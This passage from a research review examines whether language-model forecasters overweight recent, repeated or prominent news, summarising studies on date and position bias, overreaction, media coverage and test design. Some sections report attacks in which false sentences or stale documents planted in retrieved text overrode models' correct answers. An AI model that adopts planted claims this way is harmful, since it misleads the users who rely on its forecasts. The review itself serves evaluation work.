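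None of these experiments added copies of a real article to a forecasting question and measured how the model's probability changed. For the strongest models, the main uncertainty is whether they recognise when ordinary news stories share a source, particularly if an editor has cut the credit line or rewritten the opening. Small models overcounted copies even when the prompt identified the common source, and the main uncertainty is how much of that error remains when they forecast.

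## Do models give too much weight to the latest news?

Extra copies of an old report should barely move a forecast, but a new report often should. If a minister denied any plan to resign on Monday and moved out of the official residence on Thursday, a forecaster on Friday should mostly ignore the denial. The newest report deserves more weight here because the situation changed. A model makes a mistake if it favours new reports when nothing has changed.

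"Recency" can mean that a document has a newer date, that it appears later in the prompt, or that a number is the latest in a series. If a system lists its articles from oldest to newest, the newest article is also the last one the model reads, so a test has to vary date and position separately.

A newer date matters when the fact can change. Last week's interest rate replaces last year's, but a page about the 1986 World Cup is no more reliable because someone posted it yesterday. An article that appears later in the prompt deserves no extra weight unless the system sorts its articles in a meaningful order and the model knows this. In a series of numbers, the right weight for the latest one depends on how long changes last. Today's share price is close to the best guess for tomorrow's, while the latest roll of a die doesn't help predict the next one.

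### False dates on unchanged passages

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) test the effect of dates most directly in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*. They asked seven models to rank 100 passages by relevance for each of 129 search queries. They then put a false publication date in front of each passage, leaving its text unchanged, and had the models rank the passages again. The dates rose by one year per rank, from 1926 for the passage in first place to 2025 for the one in last place.

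The average date of the top ten passages became more recent with every model, by 0.8 years for Qwen2.5-72B on one set of queries and by 4.8 years for Llama 3 8B on the other. Individual passages moved by as many as 95 places. The larger models in each family generally shifted less.

Even Llama, the most affected model, ranked passages mainly by content. The average false date in its top ten shifted by 4.8 years, to about 1935, whereas ranking by date alone would have shifted it by 90 years. Each year corresponds to one place in the original ranking, so the passages in Llama's new top ten had previously averaged about tenth place, compared with 5.5 for the original top ten.

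The design also exaggerates the effect. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that moved up into it made the group newer, whatever the reason for the move. The second ranking started from the order the first had produced, and a model might reorder a list on a second pass even without dates. Putting the same date on every passage would have shown how much reordering to expect, but Fang and colleagues don't describe such a control.

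Their second test used four open models and pairs of passages that human assessors had graded equally relevant. After a model chose the more relevant passage in a pair, the researchers dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, then asked again. Llama 3 8B switched to the newer passage in 25% of pairs, Llama 3 70B in 21%, Qwen2.5-7B in 12% and Qwen2.5-72B in 9%. Because the newer date always went to the passage the model had rejected, these figures also include close choices that any added text might have reversed.

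Some of the switches may not have been mistakes. If two passages are equally relevant, preferring the one from 2025 makes sense for someone who wants current information, but not for someone researching the 1970s. A document's date is evidence when the answer may have changed, so a false date can mislead a rational reader too.

These results may not carry over to news. The dates in each pair were 45 years apart, while Lu and Zhang's forecasters read articles from a 60-day window. Fang and colleagues suggest that the size of the gap may matter. A model that favors a newer passage over one from 1980 may show no preference between articles published three days apart.

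The seven models also date from 2023 and 2024. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, still relies on this experiment for its account of how models rank dated passages. It also cites a finding that models are much more accurate on modern court cases than on nineteenth-century ones, though old legal language could explain that without any preference for newer dates. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that several newer models cite older papers than human researchers do. The gap was generally largest for citations that contrast one work with another, where GPT-5.1's choices were 2.8 years older. That study didn't test how models treat dated search results, but it counts against a general preference for newer material.

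### When a newer date should win

Some systems favour new documents by design. One of the rerankers (programs that reorder search results) in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance score by a weight that falls with its age:

weight = 2^(−(d/365)²)

Here d is the document's age in days, counted back from the end of the year the question is about. A one-year-old document gets half the weight of a new one, and a two-year-old document gets a sixteenth. The formula suits facts that change from year to year, but a month-old document keeps 99.5% of its weight, so it would weight articles about the same week's scandal almost equally.

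Ignoring dates causes the opposite error, which is relying too much on old information. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), outdated documents overrode correct answers in 16 of 66 cases for GPT-4o and 27 of 77 for Claude. A rule that favoured the newest document reduced both counts to zero when the dates were correct. In a larger and more realistic test, correct dates lowered the error rate by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and with false dates the system never selected the up-to-date document.

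*When Old Facts Return* (2026) warns that even when dates are correct, sorting by date can crowd out relevant documents, and a model told to favour recent statements can still pick the wrong value. Old news also matters more for forecasts than for questions about the present. The newest article gives the current finance minister's name, but the minister's chance of surviving a scandal depends partly on how previous scandals ended, and the articles about those may be years old.

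### Later in the prompt

Position is easier to test, because moving text doesn't change the facts in it. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 systems, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. For questions that a system answered correctly from memory, they gave it documents in which one sentence supported a particular wrong answer, and counted how often the system adopted that answer. They placed the false sentence near the beginning, middle or end of its document and kept the documents in the same order.

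The table shows the percentage of correct answers that the system replaced with the false sentence's answer when it was told to trust the documents even if they seemed mistaken.

| Question set | System | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Average of 15 | 31.4 | 30.3 | 37.0 |
| | GPT-5.6 | 20.4 | 20.7 | 19.9 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 19.1 |
| HotpotQA | Average of 15 | 35.8 | 32.8 | 41.3 |
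| | GPT-5.6 | 20.3 | 17.6 | 25.7 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.0 | 19.7 | 29.1 |
| SearchQA | Average of 15 | 29.3 | 26.9 | 35.0 |
| | GPT-5.6 | 13.9 | 9.9 | 23.0 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.6 | 17.0 | 16.7 |

On average, a false sentence was most persuasive at the end, but this pattern does not hold reliably for individual systems. GPT-5.6 was unaffected by position on TriviaQA, but on SearchQA it adopted the wrong answer more than twice as often when that answer came at the end as when it came in the middle.

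These figures have no margins of error, so Zhou and colleagues ran a more careful comparison of two models on 300 questions each. When the instructions favoured the documents, the result for the end position was higher than for the middle by 10.9 percentage points in one model (95% interval 4.5 to 17.7) and 9.6 in the other (2.5 to 16.7). When the instructions let the models prefer their own knowledge, the differences were 5.0 and 6.6 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The beginning and the middle did not differ reliably in any of these comparisons.

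The instructions had a larger effect than the sentence's position. Telling systems to trust the documents raised the share of wrong answers by 11 to 13.5 percentage points on average, while moving the sentence from the beginning to the end raised it by about 6.

For a forecaster that reads ten articles, the order of whole documents matters more than the order of sentences within one. Zhou and colleagues tested document order only on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, using 500 questions. They put the altered document first, second or last among four. Under instructions to trust the documents, Qwen adopted the wrong answer 11.6 percentage points more often when the altered document came last than when it came first. Llama's difference was 3.8 points, which could be chance. Under the more permissive instructions, the differences were 8.1 and 6.2 points, and chance would not easily explain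 either.

The other three documents in that test were about unrelated subjects. In a real forecast, most of the articles are relevant to the question and some of them conflict, so the model has other evidence to weigh against the last one. If the effect persists there, listing articles from oldest to newest would give the latest news more influence, and the reverse order would give it less.

### The S&P 500 forecast

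Karkar and Chopra conclude that recent headlines displaced a model's correct estimate in one case. A question dated June 11, 2025 asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13. Without news, the model put the chance at 34%. After reading snippets from the preceding days about "record highs", an index "flirting with 6000" and strategists raising their targets, it raised its estimate to 54%. The index finished below 6,050.

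The model's written reasoning suggests that its forecast rose from 34% to 54% because it learned where the index stood, rather than because it gave the news too much weight. Without news, it didn't know the index's level, so it considered several possibilities. It gave a chance of about 10% if the index was at 5,800, 25% to 40% if it was between 5,900 and 5,980, and 50% to 65% if it had already reached 6,000. The 34% was an average over these cases. The snippets then reported that the index had returned to 6,000, and the new forecast of 54% fell within the range the model had already given for that case.

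The 54% may still have been too high. From 6,000, the index needed to rise 0.8% in two trading days. If daily changes have a standard deviation of 1% and no trend, the chance of that is about 28%. But the headlines only exposed this error by showing which case applied. They didn't create it, because the model had already given a range of 50% to 65% for that case in its answer without news.

As with the tariff question, the outcome alone can't show whether the model gave the news too much weight. Karkar and Chopra also chose the case to illustrate a failure. Even if a model uses news perfectly, the news will turn some right answers wrong, and a search through 150 questions will find some of them. Finance was also the category where news helped most. Putting the snippets at the end of the prompt gave the model newer information, more information and a different final passage all at once.

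To show a bias, a researcher needs many forecasts and a pattern in the errors. If the model overreacts to new information, its forecasts should be too high after it raises them and too low after it lowers them.

### Measuring overreaction

Economists look for that pattern with an error-revision regression. The forecaster predicts the same quantity twice, before and after seeing a new piece of information. The revision is the second forecast minus the first, and the error is the actual outcome minus the second forecast. The regression estimates how well the revision predicts the error:

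x(t+1) − F(t) = a + b × [F(t) − F(t−1)] + noise

Here x(t+1) is the outcome, F(t) is the latest forecast of it and F(t−1) is the forecast from the previous period. If the forecaster uses information well, b is zero, because the revision doesn't help predict the forecast's error. If b is negative, the forecaster overreacts, since outcomes fall short of the forecast after upward revisions. If b is positive, the forecaster underreacts.

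In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied this test to Qwen3-32B. The model saw 40 values from a simulated series and predicted the next two, then saw another value and predicted again. Each value was a fraction ρ of the one before plus a random shock, so the best forecast of the next value was ρ times the latest one. After a value of 30, the best forecast would be 6 if ρ was 0.2 and 24 if ρ was 0.8.

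The estimates of b ran from −0.456 when ρ was 0 to −0.260 when ρ was 1, and all six were clearly below zero. With b at −0.456, if the model raised a forecast from 0 to 10 after a new value, the outcome would average about 5.4. Earlier experiments with people also found the strongest overreaction in the series where shocks faded fastest.

The size of b doesn't reliably show the size of the mistake, though. When ρ is 0, the best forecast never changes, so every revision is an error. The regression then gives a b of −0.5 for any forecaster whose one-step and two-step forecasts vary equally, whether by a lot or a little. Random noise in the forecasts also pushes b down, because an accidental overestimate makes the revision larger and the error more negative.

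The prompt's wording may also have contributed. Gao and colleagues asked for the change from the latest value, which encourages the model to treat that value as a starting point. A model that always answered "no change" would have a b of −0.5 when ρ is 0 and zero when ρ is 1, so Qwen's estimate of −0.260 when ρ is 1 must have some other cause, such as projecting a recent rise or fall into the future.

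Their test with real share prices doesn't depend on this regression. Qwen received a company's last twelve monthly returns, without names or dates, and predicted the next one. For each extra percentage point of return in the latest month, its forecast was 0.39 points higher. An extra point one month earlier added 0.11, and an extra point two months earlier added less than 0.04. Monthly returns tend to reverse slightly, so the right weight on the latest month is, if anything, below zero.

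### Larger models on similar series

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used the same kind of simulated series and got a different answer from larger models. They showed each model a chart of the past values and estimated how persistent its forecasts implied the series was:

forecast of the value s steps ahead = c + (perceived ρ)^s × latest value + noise

In forecasts one step ahead, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro had a perceived ρ (the persistence implied by their forecasts) close to the true one. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Bini and colleagues class as smaller models, treated the series as more persistent than it was, and so gave the latest value too much weight.

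The three larger models made the same mistake when they forecast five steps ahead, where the latest value should hardly matter. If ρ is 0.6, the correct weight on that value is 0.6^5, or 8%, but a forecaster who thinks ρ is 0.8 would give it 33%. The larger models' one-step forecasts also became less accurate when the prompt told them what kind of process had generated the data, even though that information should have made the task easier.

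### Small models reading headlines

The evidence for underreaction comes from forecasts about real events. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* introduces EvolveCast, a set of 1,613 pairs, each containing a yes-or-no question from Metaculus and a related news item. The researchers took new comments on the site as a sign that something had happened, searched for articles from the week before each comment, and kept the one that matched it best. Six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters gave one forecast as of the day the question opened and another, with the headline in the prompt, as of the day of the news. The researchers compared the change between the two forecasts with the change in the average human forecast over the same period.

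The researchers conclude that the models changed their forecasts far too little. The changes were also often in the wrong direction. When they classified each forecast as moving up, moving down or staying the same, the best model matched the humans 35% of the time. The models did better when asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, with the best one matching the humans 49% of the time.

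Several features of the comparison could make the models look less responsive than they were. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't match a human change from 60% to 63%. The researchers transformed the human probabilities, which turned 100% into 0.73 and left 50% at 0.50, but only rescaled the models' answers to run from 0 to 1. Their main measure of size squares the gap between the human and model changes, so it doesn't distinguish moving too little from moving too far.

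The change in the human forecasts also reflected everything that had happened since the question opened, including other news, other people's comments and the approaching deadline, while the model was given a single headline. If a minister's position had weakened over two months, the crowd might have moved 30 points in that time, while the latest headline alone justified a change of 5.

The researchers partly addressed this by giving three of the models every news item in date order. Agreement with the humans fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 30% for the 8-billion-parameter model. When asked only for the direction, the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly answered "up" in 278 cases where the human forecast had not changed, compared with 221 when it saw only the latest item. Older headlines were therefore still influencing the answer, even though the newest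 one came last in the prompt. This looks more like giving too much weight to old news than to the latest, and it fits Lu and Zhang's finding that forecasts rose when they added articles.

### Can models overreact and underreact?

The studies differ in nearly everything that could affect the result:

| Study | Models | New information | Standard of comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | A number in a list | Actual outcomes | Moved too far |
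| Bini and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro | A point on a chart | True persistence | About right one step ahead, too far at five steps |
| Bini and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash | A point on a chart | True persistence | Moved too far |
| *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* | Six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | A headline | Human forecasters | Moved too little |

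Model size can explain part of the disagreement between the two studies of simulated series, but not why the smallest models of all changed their forecasts too little. The type of information probably matters more. A new number in a series is plainly relevant, so the model only has to decide how much weight to give it. With a headline, the model first has to work out whether it is relevant, and a small model that fails to do this won't change its forecast.

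The standard of comparison matters too, because human forecasters can themselves move too far or too little, whereas a simulated series has a known best forecast. If the Metaculus crowd overreacts to news, a model that moves less than the crowd could be right. Scoring the same forecasts against what happened would help settle this. The error-revision regression works for probabilities if the outcome is coded as 1 or 0. If b were −0.4, events whose probability a model had raised from 15% to 40% would happen only about 30% of the time.

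A single value of b can still hide large errors, because a model may overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. Suppose a model moves its forecast 10 points in the direction of any news it reads, whether that is a rumour that justifies no change or a resignation letter that justifies a change of 40 points. If one news item in four is like the letter and the rest are like the rumour, the errors cancel and b is zero, although every revision is the wrong size.

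## What happens to subjects the news covers heavily or hardly at all?

A model can react only to the articles in its prompt, and most forecasting systems pass on a fixed number of them. Lu and Zhang's system kept at most ten. Suppose someone asks whether a small port will reopen in March, and the archive holds six articles about the port and 400 about a national dockworkers' strike that use much the same words. If the search program picked ten articles at random, there would be an 86% chance that none was about the port. Real search programs do better, but as coverage of the strike grows, more of those articles will happen to resemble the query.

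The limit also hides from the model how much coverage a subject gets, because a subject with 4,000 articles and a subject with ten both fill ten places. The volume still affects what those ten articles contain. If a scandal produces 400 articles a week, the ten newest cover about four hours and probably report the same development, while ten articles about an obscure agency may go back a year. The scandal articles could give the model a detailed account of this morning's statement but leave out the confidence vote that the minister won three weeks ago. Sorting by relevance instead of date makes this less likely, but it can still select ten versions of the same story.

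### When the search changes the question

In Karkar and Chopra's MATS case from section 1, articles about a trucking show changed how a model interpreted the question. Without news, the model gave a probability of 0.58 that the academic programme would open applications in March. It noted that the programme had usually opened them around then, and it listed the ambiguous acronym as a strong reason for doubt.

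After reading the news, the model still noticed the ambiguity, but now wrote that "the most common 'MATS' is the trucking show". If the question is about that show, the model's reasoning is sound. The show takes place in late March, so registration would normally open months earlier. The model put the probability at 0.30, then raised it to 0.35 in case the question meant something else.

The forecast depends on how much weight the model gives each reading:

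P(yes) = P(programme) × P(yes if programme) + P(show) × P(yes if show)

If the chance of a yes is 60% for the academic programme and 10% for the trucking show, a forecast of 35% gives the two readings equal weight. News about the show is irrelevant to when the programme opens its applications, so it could lower the forecast only by shifting weight to the wrong reading.

Some shift toward the more prominent meaning of an acronym would be reasonable, because that meaning is usually the more likely one. But the word "applications" fits a programme better than a trade show, and people on forecasting sites often ask about things that get little press. The model also had little else to help it interpret the acronym, since Karkar and Chopra gave it only the question and the date it was written. Resolution criteria would probably have named the programme. A single case doesn't show how often such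 misreadings happen, but the same risk exists for any person or company that shares a name with a more famous one.

### Which outlets reach the model

Search systems also differ in which outlets they select. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) compared Google News with three models that could search the web. Every evening for a week in May 2025, they asked each model for the ten latest online articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and US tariffs, and collected the top ten Google News results for the same topics.

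| System | Links returned | Outlets in total | Average outlets per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 1,657 | 127 | 11.1 |

GPT-4o-Mini returned almost as many links as Google News but took them from fewer than half as many outlets. It averaged 13 links per outlet, compared with about 6 for Google News. It was also the only model that spread its links across outlets significantly more unevenly than Google News. Gemini used fewer outlets per topic, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.093). Gemini returned only about five links per answer, but adjusting for the number of links didn't change the results.

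The models also returned different kinds of sources. GPT-4o-Mini returned the largest share of news sites and Claude the smallest. Claude more often returned official and campaigning organisations, such as the White House, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Human Rights Watch. All three models gave less prominence to the New York Times and the Guardian than Google News did.

GPT-4o-Mini ranked 68 outlets with publicly documented OpenAI partnerships higher than the other systems did and gave them a larger share of its links. Minici and colleagues suggest the partnerships may have caused this. Another possibility is that outlets without an agreement are more likely to block OpenAI's software from reading their pages.

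GPT-4o-Mini and Claude returned somewhat more right-leaning outlets than Google News, and Gemini returned slightly more left-leaning ones, according to ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets. The site rated GPT-4o-Mini's outlets much higher for factual accuracy than Google News's, and Claude's slightly lower. But all three models did better than Google News on Wikipedia's list of reliable sources, so whether Claude's outlets are more reliable than Google News's depends on who rates them.

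These preferences were stable. When the researchers repeated GPT-4o-Mini's searches on ten topics, the median overlap between the links returned was 0.8, where 1 means identical. Telling the models the user's age, sex, wealth or politics made no significant difference. A forecasting system that averages several runs of the same model will therefore probably draw on much the same outlets in each run.

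As section 2 explained, a story that appears in many different newspapers at once is probably important. If a model's search results always come from the same few outlets, they don't show whether others carried the story, and a lack of results isn't evidence that the press was silent. Official websites have a different problem, because a ministry chooses what to publish about its own minister.

The audit recorded links but didn't test whether a different set of outlets would change a model's answer. It also covered only prominent topics, and newer models may select outlets differently.

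### Conflicts with little coverage

A subject's prominence can also affect what a model learns in training. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested forecasts for 22 countries, most of them with active conflicts, without giving the models any news. She measured coverage from January 2020 to February 2026 as

attention ratio = average monthly English-language articles / average monthly conflict events

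The ratio of coverage to conflict was 0.29 for Myanmar and 63.9 for Israel, a 224-fold gap before rounding. Ukraine had 1.1 million articles but ranked in the middle, at 4.21, because it also had the most conflict events. Belarus and Poland had high ratios because they had almost no conflict events.

Nemkova gave Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o the name of a country and a 30-day period, and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether conflict deaths would exceed 130% of their recent level. In a second test, the models also received the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months. The table shows how often each model predicted an escalation, calculated from the published precision and recall.

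| Attention ratio | Cases | Actual escalations | Llama | GPT-4o | Llama with event counts | GPT-4o with event counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 210 | 25% | 100% | 69% | 33% | 20% |
| 2 to 10 | 330 | 22% | 64% | 39% | 29% | 25% |
| Over 10 | 120 | 4% | 29% | 0% | 29% | 23% |

Given only the country and period, Llama predicted an escalation in every case from the least covered countries, and GPT-4o predicted none in the most covered ones. If more coverage simply led to higher forecasts, the pattern would be the opposite.

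However, Llama seems to have answered yes for countries it associated with war, whether or not their wars got much coverage. It also predicted an escalation in all 30 test months for both Ukraine and Israel, which had the highest attention ratio. It never predicted one for Poland, Belarus, Colombia, Lebanon or Mexico. Lebanon is an exception to the pattern, since deaths there escalated in 8 of the 30 months.

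Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories and don't forecast. That is a fair description of the answers, but the test provided too little information for much else. A model given only the country and the month can't tell a quiet month from a dangerous one unless it recalls the events from training. If it estimates a 20% chance of escalation each month, it should answer no every time to a yes-or-no question. GPT-4o was correct in 115 of 120 cases from the most covered countries. It missed all five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel, but five are too few to show much about its ability to detect them. Llama's constant yes was a real error, because it was wrong in three-quarters of the cases from the least covered countries.

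Nemkova also finds that the event counts usually made the forecasts worse. Her measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted escalations that happened) with recall (the share of actual escalations that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the event counts, Llama's F1 fell from 0.374 to 0.252 and GPT-4o's from 0.333 to 0.168. Both scores improved only for the most covered countries, where GPT-4o's F1 had been zero without the counts.

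The F1 score rewards a model for answering yes too often, because it gives no credit for correctly predicting that nothing will happen. Always answering yes scores 0.403 in the least covered countries, while always answering no scores zero. The event counts raised the share of correct answers from 44% to 62% for Llama and from 59% to 64% for GPT-4o, though always answering no would have been right 80% of the time.

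The counts made both models predict escalations at similar rates in all three groups of countries, but didn't help the models pick the right months. Llama's predicted escalations came true 21% of the time and GPT-4o's 16%, while 20% of all cases escalated. A simple statistical model whose inputs didn't identify the country did better, with an F1 of 0.402. But it was trained on 968 earlier cases and used recent data on deaths, which the language models didn't get.

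Section 3 suggested that a model's estimates from memory would follow media coverage more closely than people's do. This study isn't a good test of that idea, because Nemkova asked about increases in violence rather than its level. A model could greatly overestimate how many people die in a heavily covered war and still have no reason to expect next month to be worse. If English-language news mentions a neglected country mainly when people are killed there, a model may also have learned little about that country except violence. The content of the coverage would then matter more than the amount, but Nemkova couldn't check this without access to the training data.

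### Tests of availability

The availability heuristic in people depends on which examples come to mind, and a rough equivalent for a model is an example in its prompt. Large benchmarks of cognitive bias include tests of this kind, but they don't establish how much more a vivid example shifts a model's answer than its value as evidence justifies.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran 30,000 tests covering 30 biases on 20 models and found each bias in at least some of the models. In one test, a marketing manager at a cleaning products company estimates whether another firm's planned eco-friendly range will succeed. A second version adds that a rival recently launched a similar range and gained 25% in market share. Comparing the two versions shows how the added example changes the estimate, but a higher estimate could be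 sensible, because the rival's success is also evidence that such products sell.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reuses these tests alongside three other collections. One of its four groups of biases is called "Information Processing & Salience", but the results for that group measure whether a model's choice between two answers depends on which comes first. Order affected the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. Huang and colleagues state that their benchmark doesn't cover the availability heuristic. They also report average shifts of 3 to 8 percentage points in judgments of likelihood and similar questions, but these averages combine all 30 of Malberg and colleagues' biases.

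Another of their experiments, closer to this subject, used prompts saying that vivid or recent events often feel more likely than they are. Some of the prompts added that ease of recall is an unreliable guide to frequency. A simple classifier used the model's internal activity to identify which instruction the model had read, and was right about 98% of the time. This shows that the model represents the two instructions differently, but not that a vivid event changes its estimates.

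A story with almost no evidential value makes a better test. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, give the example of a traveller who remembers a friend's emergency landing and asks whether flying or driving is safer. Statistics answer that question, so the story should hardly matter. They tested 45 models on eight biases, with 3,750 prompts for availability bias. On those prompts, phi-4 gave the biased answer 5% of the time, QwQ-32B-preview 12% and Phi-3.5-mini 22%. More detailed prompts reduced the bias by up to 14.9%.

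Knipper and colleagues don't describe a version of the prompts without the story, so a model that already rated driving as safer would count as biased even if the story had no effect on it. Malberg and colleagues compare prompts with and without their added examples, but those examples contain evidence, so neither benchmark isolates the effect of salience.

### Which issues a model considers important

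There appears to be no published experiment in which a model reads news in its prompt and then names the country's most important problems, as McCombs and Shaw asked voters in Chapel Hill to do. The nearest work is *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (2023), in which models were trained on the news rather than given it in the prompt. Agenda-setting in the strict sense is therefore untested for retrieved news. The effect of retrieved news on risk ratings, such as how serious a threat a model considers crime after reading a week of crime reports, also seems untested.

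Models already make judgments of this kind whenever someone asks for a briefing. Minici and colleagues estimate that 1.3% to 5% of queries to AI assistants seek news. A manager might ask for the main risks facing a company this month, and the assistant has to decide what to put first. If all ten search results are about a data breach at a competitor, the breach will probably lead the briefing, and a supply contract that expires in three weeks may not appear. This could happen even if the model weighed every article correctly.

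## How can prominence be tested apart from evidence?

The most direct test is to ask a model the same forecasting question twice, with the same facts in both prompts, and change only how prominent those facts are. If the forecast moves by more than chance would explain, prominence caused the change, provided that nothing else differed. Most of the work in running such a test is ruling out other differences.

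### Two prompts for one question

Suppose the question is again whether a finance minister will resign by the end of the month. The low-prominence prompt contains one report, in which an opposition leader demands the resignation, and four articles of the same length about unrelated subjects. The high-prominence prompt contains five copies of the report. The researcher pastes the articles in directly, because a search program might return different ones each time, and runs each prompt in a separate conversation so that the first answer can't influence the second.

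The same plan works for other features:

| Feature | Low prominence | High prominence | How evidence could slip in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | One report, four off-topic articles | Five copies of the report | Editors may have chosen to repeat the story |
| Outlets | Five copies from one outlet | Five copies from five outlets | Wider pickup is some evidence |
| Date | Report dated three weeks ago | Same report dated yesterday | An old demand may have lapsed |
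| Order | Report in the middle | Report last | The model may assume the list runs from old to new |
| Headline | Demand only in the twentieth paragraph | Demand in the headline | A headline shows what the editor thought important |
| On-topic articles | One report, four off-topic articles | One report, four neutral articles about the minister | The neutral articles may contain relevant facts |

A researcher can close some of these gaps by explaining in both prompts how the articles were assembled. If the prompt says that a program chose at random how many copies of each article to include, the number of copies has a likelihood ratio of 1, so any response to it is a mistake. Without that statement, the test is closer to ordinary use, but part of any rise in the forecast may be reasonable. Running the test with and without the statement shows how much of the effect it removes.

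Testing six features one at a time takes at most twelve prompts per question, whereas testing every combination of six two-way features takes 64. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) varied the opinions, conflicts of interest and presentation of several sources, which produced 2,304 conditions. Testing every order of the articles can also become impractical, because k articles can appear in k! orders, or 120 for five articles. *What Gets Cited* (2026) therefore used only two sources per prompt, which need two orders. A solution that needs fewer prompts is to draw a random order for each question and use it in both of the prompts being compared.

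### Measuring the shift

For each question i, the shift d(i) is the log-odds of the high-prominence forecast minus the log-odds of the low-prominence one, as in section 2. The estimate of the salience effect is the mean of these paired differences over n questions:

mean d = [d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n)] / n

The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, and the 95% interval is the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

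*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of question-by-question comparison because it removes the variation between questions. Forecasts of 15% for a resignation and 90% for a rate cut differ for reasons unrelated to prominence. If the high-prominence and low-prominence forecasts vary equally across questions and correlate at 0.9, pairing removes 90% of the variance that comparing two separate sets of questions would have.

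Log-odds magnify small changes in probability near 0 and 1. A move from 1% to 2% counts as much as a move from 33% to 50%, and a forecast of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds. A few rounded answers could therefore dominate the mean. Setting a limit before the test, such as treating anything below 1% as 1%, helps, as does also reporting the mean change in probability.

Testing many features on many models will also produce some shifts by chance, so Metales and colleagues adjusted their significance tests for 112 comparisons.

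### Crossing strong and weak evidence with prominence

A single pair of prompts shows whether prominence moves a forecast, but not whether the movement is large compared with the effect of real evidence. A factorial design answers that by combining each level of evidence with each level of prominence. In this invented example, the weak report is the opposition leader's demand and the strong report says that the prime minister has begun interviewing successors:

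| | One copy | Five copies | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak report | 10% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Strong report | 50% | 59% | 0.36 |

Copies add 0.37 to the log-odds, averaged over the two rows. Replacing the weak report with the strong one adds about 2.19, averaged over the two columns, so the salience effect is about a sixth as large as the evidence effect.

The two shifts are nearly equal in log-odds, although one is 4 percentage points and the other is 9. Suppose the model's forecast with no report was 8%. The weak report then added 0.25 to the log-odds, and the strong one added 2.44. A model that counted every copy as a new independent report would add those amounts four more times, so copies of the strong report would move its forecast about ten times as far as copies of the weak one. The nearly equal shifts suggest instead that the model responds to the amount of coverage, regardless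 of its content.

A third row, with a report that makes a resignation less likely, would further separate these explanations. Extra copies of a statement of support from the prime minister, for example, should lower the forecast if the model counts copies as confirmation, but raise it if the model treats much-discussed events as likely.

The strong report also checks the test itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured changes in models' behaviour after deliberately causing changes of known strength, as a laboratory checks a scale with a known weight. If a forecast doesn't change even in response to news that a successor is being chosen, its failure to change in response to copies is no evidence of good judgment, because the model may have ignored the articles.

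Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, ran a larger factorial test on 13 models, using 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagree. They varied a source's past reliability, the quality of the current evidence and whether reports rested on independent evidence. In separate prompts, they varied the order of the text independently of the order of the events it described. The numbers below are percentage-point changes in the share of answers favouring one side, taken from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The sign shows only the direction of the change.

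| Model | Past reliability swapped | Independence | Time of events | Order of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |

These models respond so differently to different features that a single "salience score" would hide most of the important differences. GPT-6 Sol ignored text order, as it should, but in this test it also largely ignored whether reports were independent. The models chose between two claims, so their answers don't show how far a probability would have moved.

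### Reruns and the noise floor

Identical reruns show how much results vary by chance, which affects some statistics more than others. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), where a model judged pairs of answers, an unchanged rerun moved the total score by about a point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. A small shift in the mean forecast can therefore be real even if individual forecasts are noisy, but a count of forecasts that crossed 50% means little without the same count from reruns.

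The noise floor also varies widely between systems and tasks. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), which asked a model for 6,075 forecasts three times each, about 96% of the variance was between cases and very little was between repeats. By contrast, *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) repeated 100 ranking requests a day later and got the same ranking for only 78. Agreement between runs on the same day was about as low, so the delay wasn't the cause. A researcher should still alternate high- and low-prominence runs, because a provider can update a model partway through a test.

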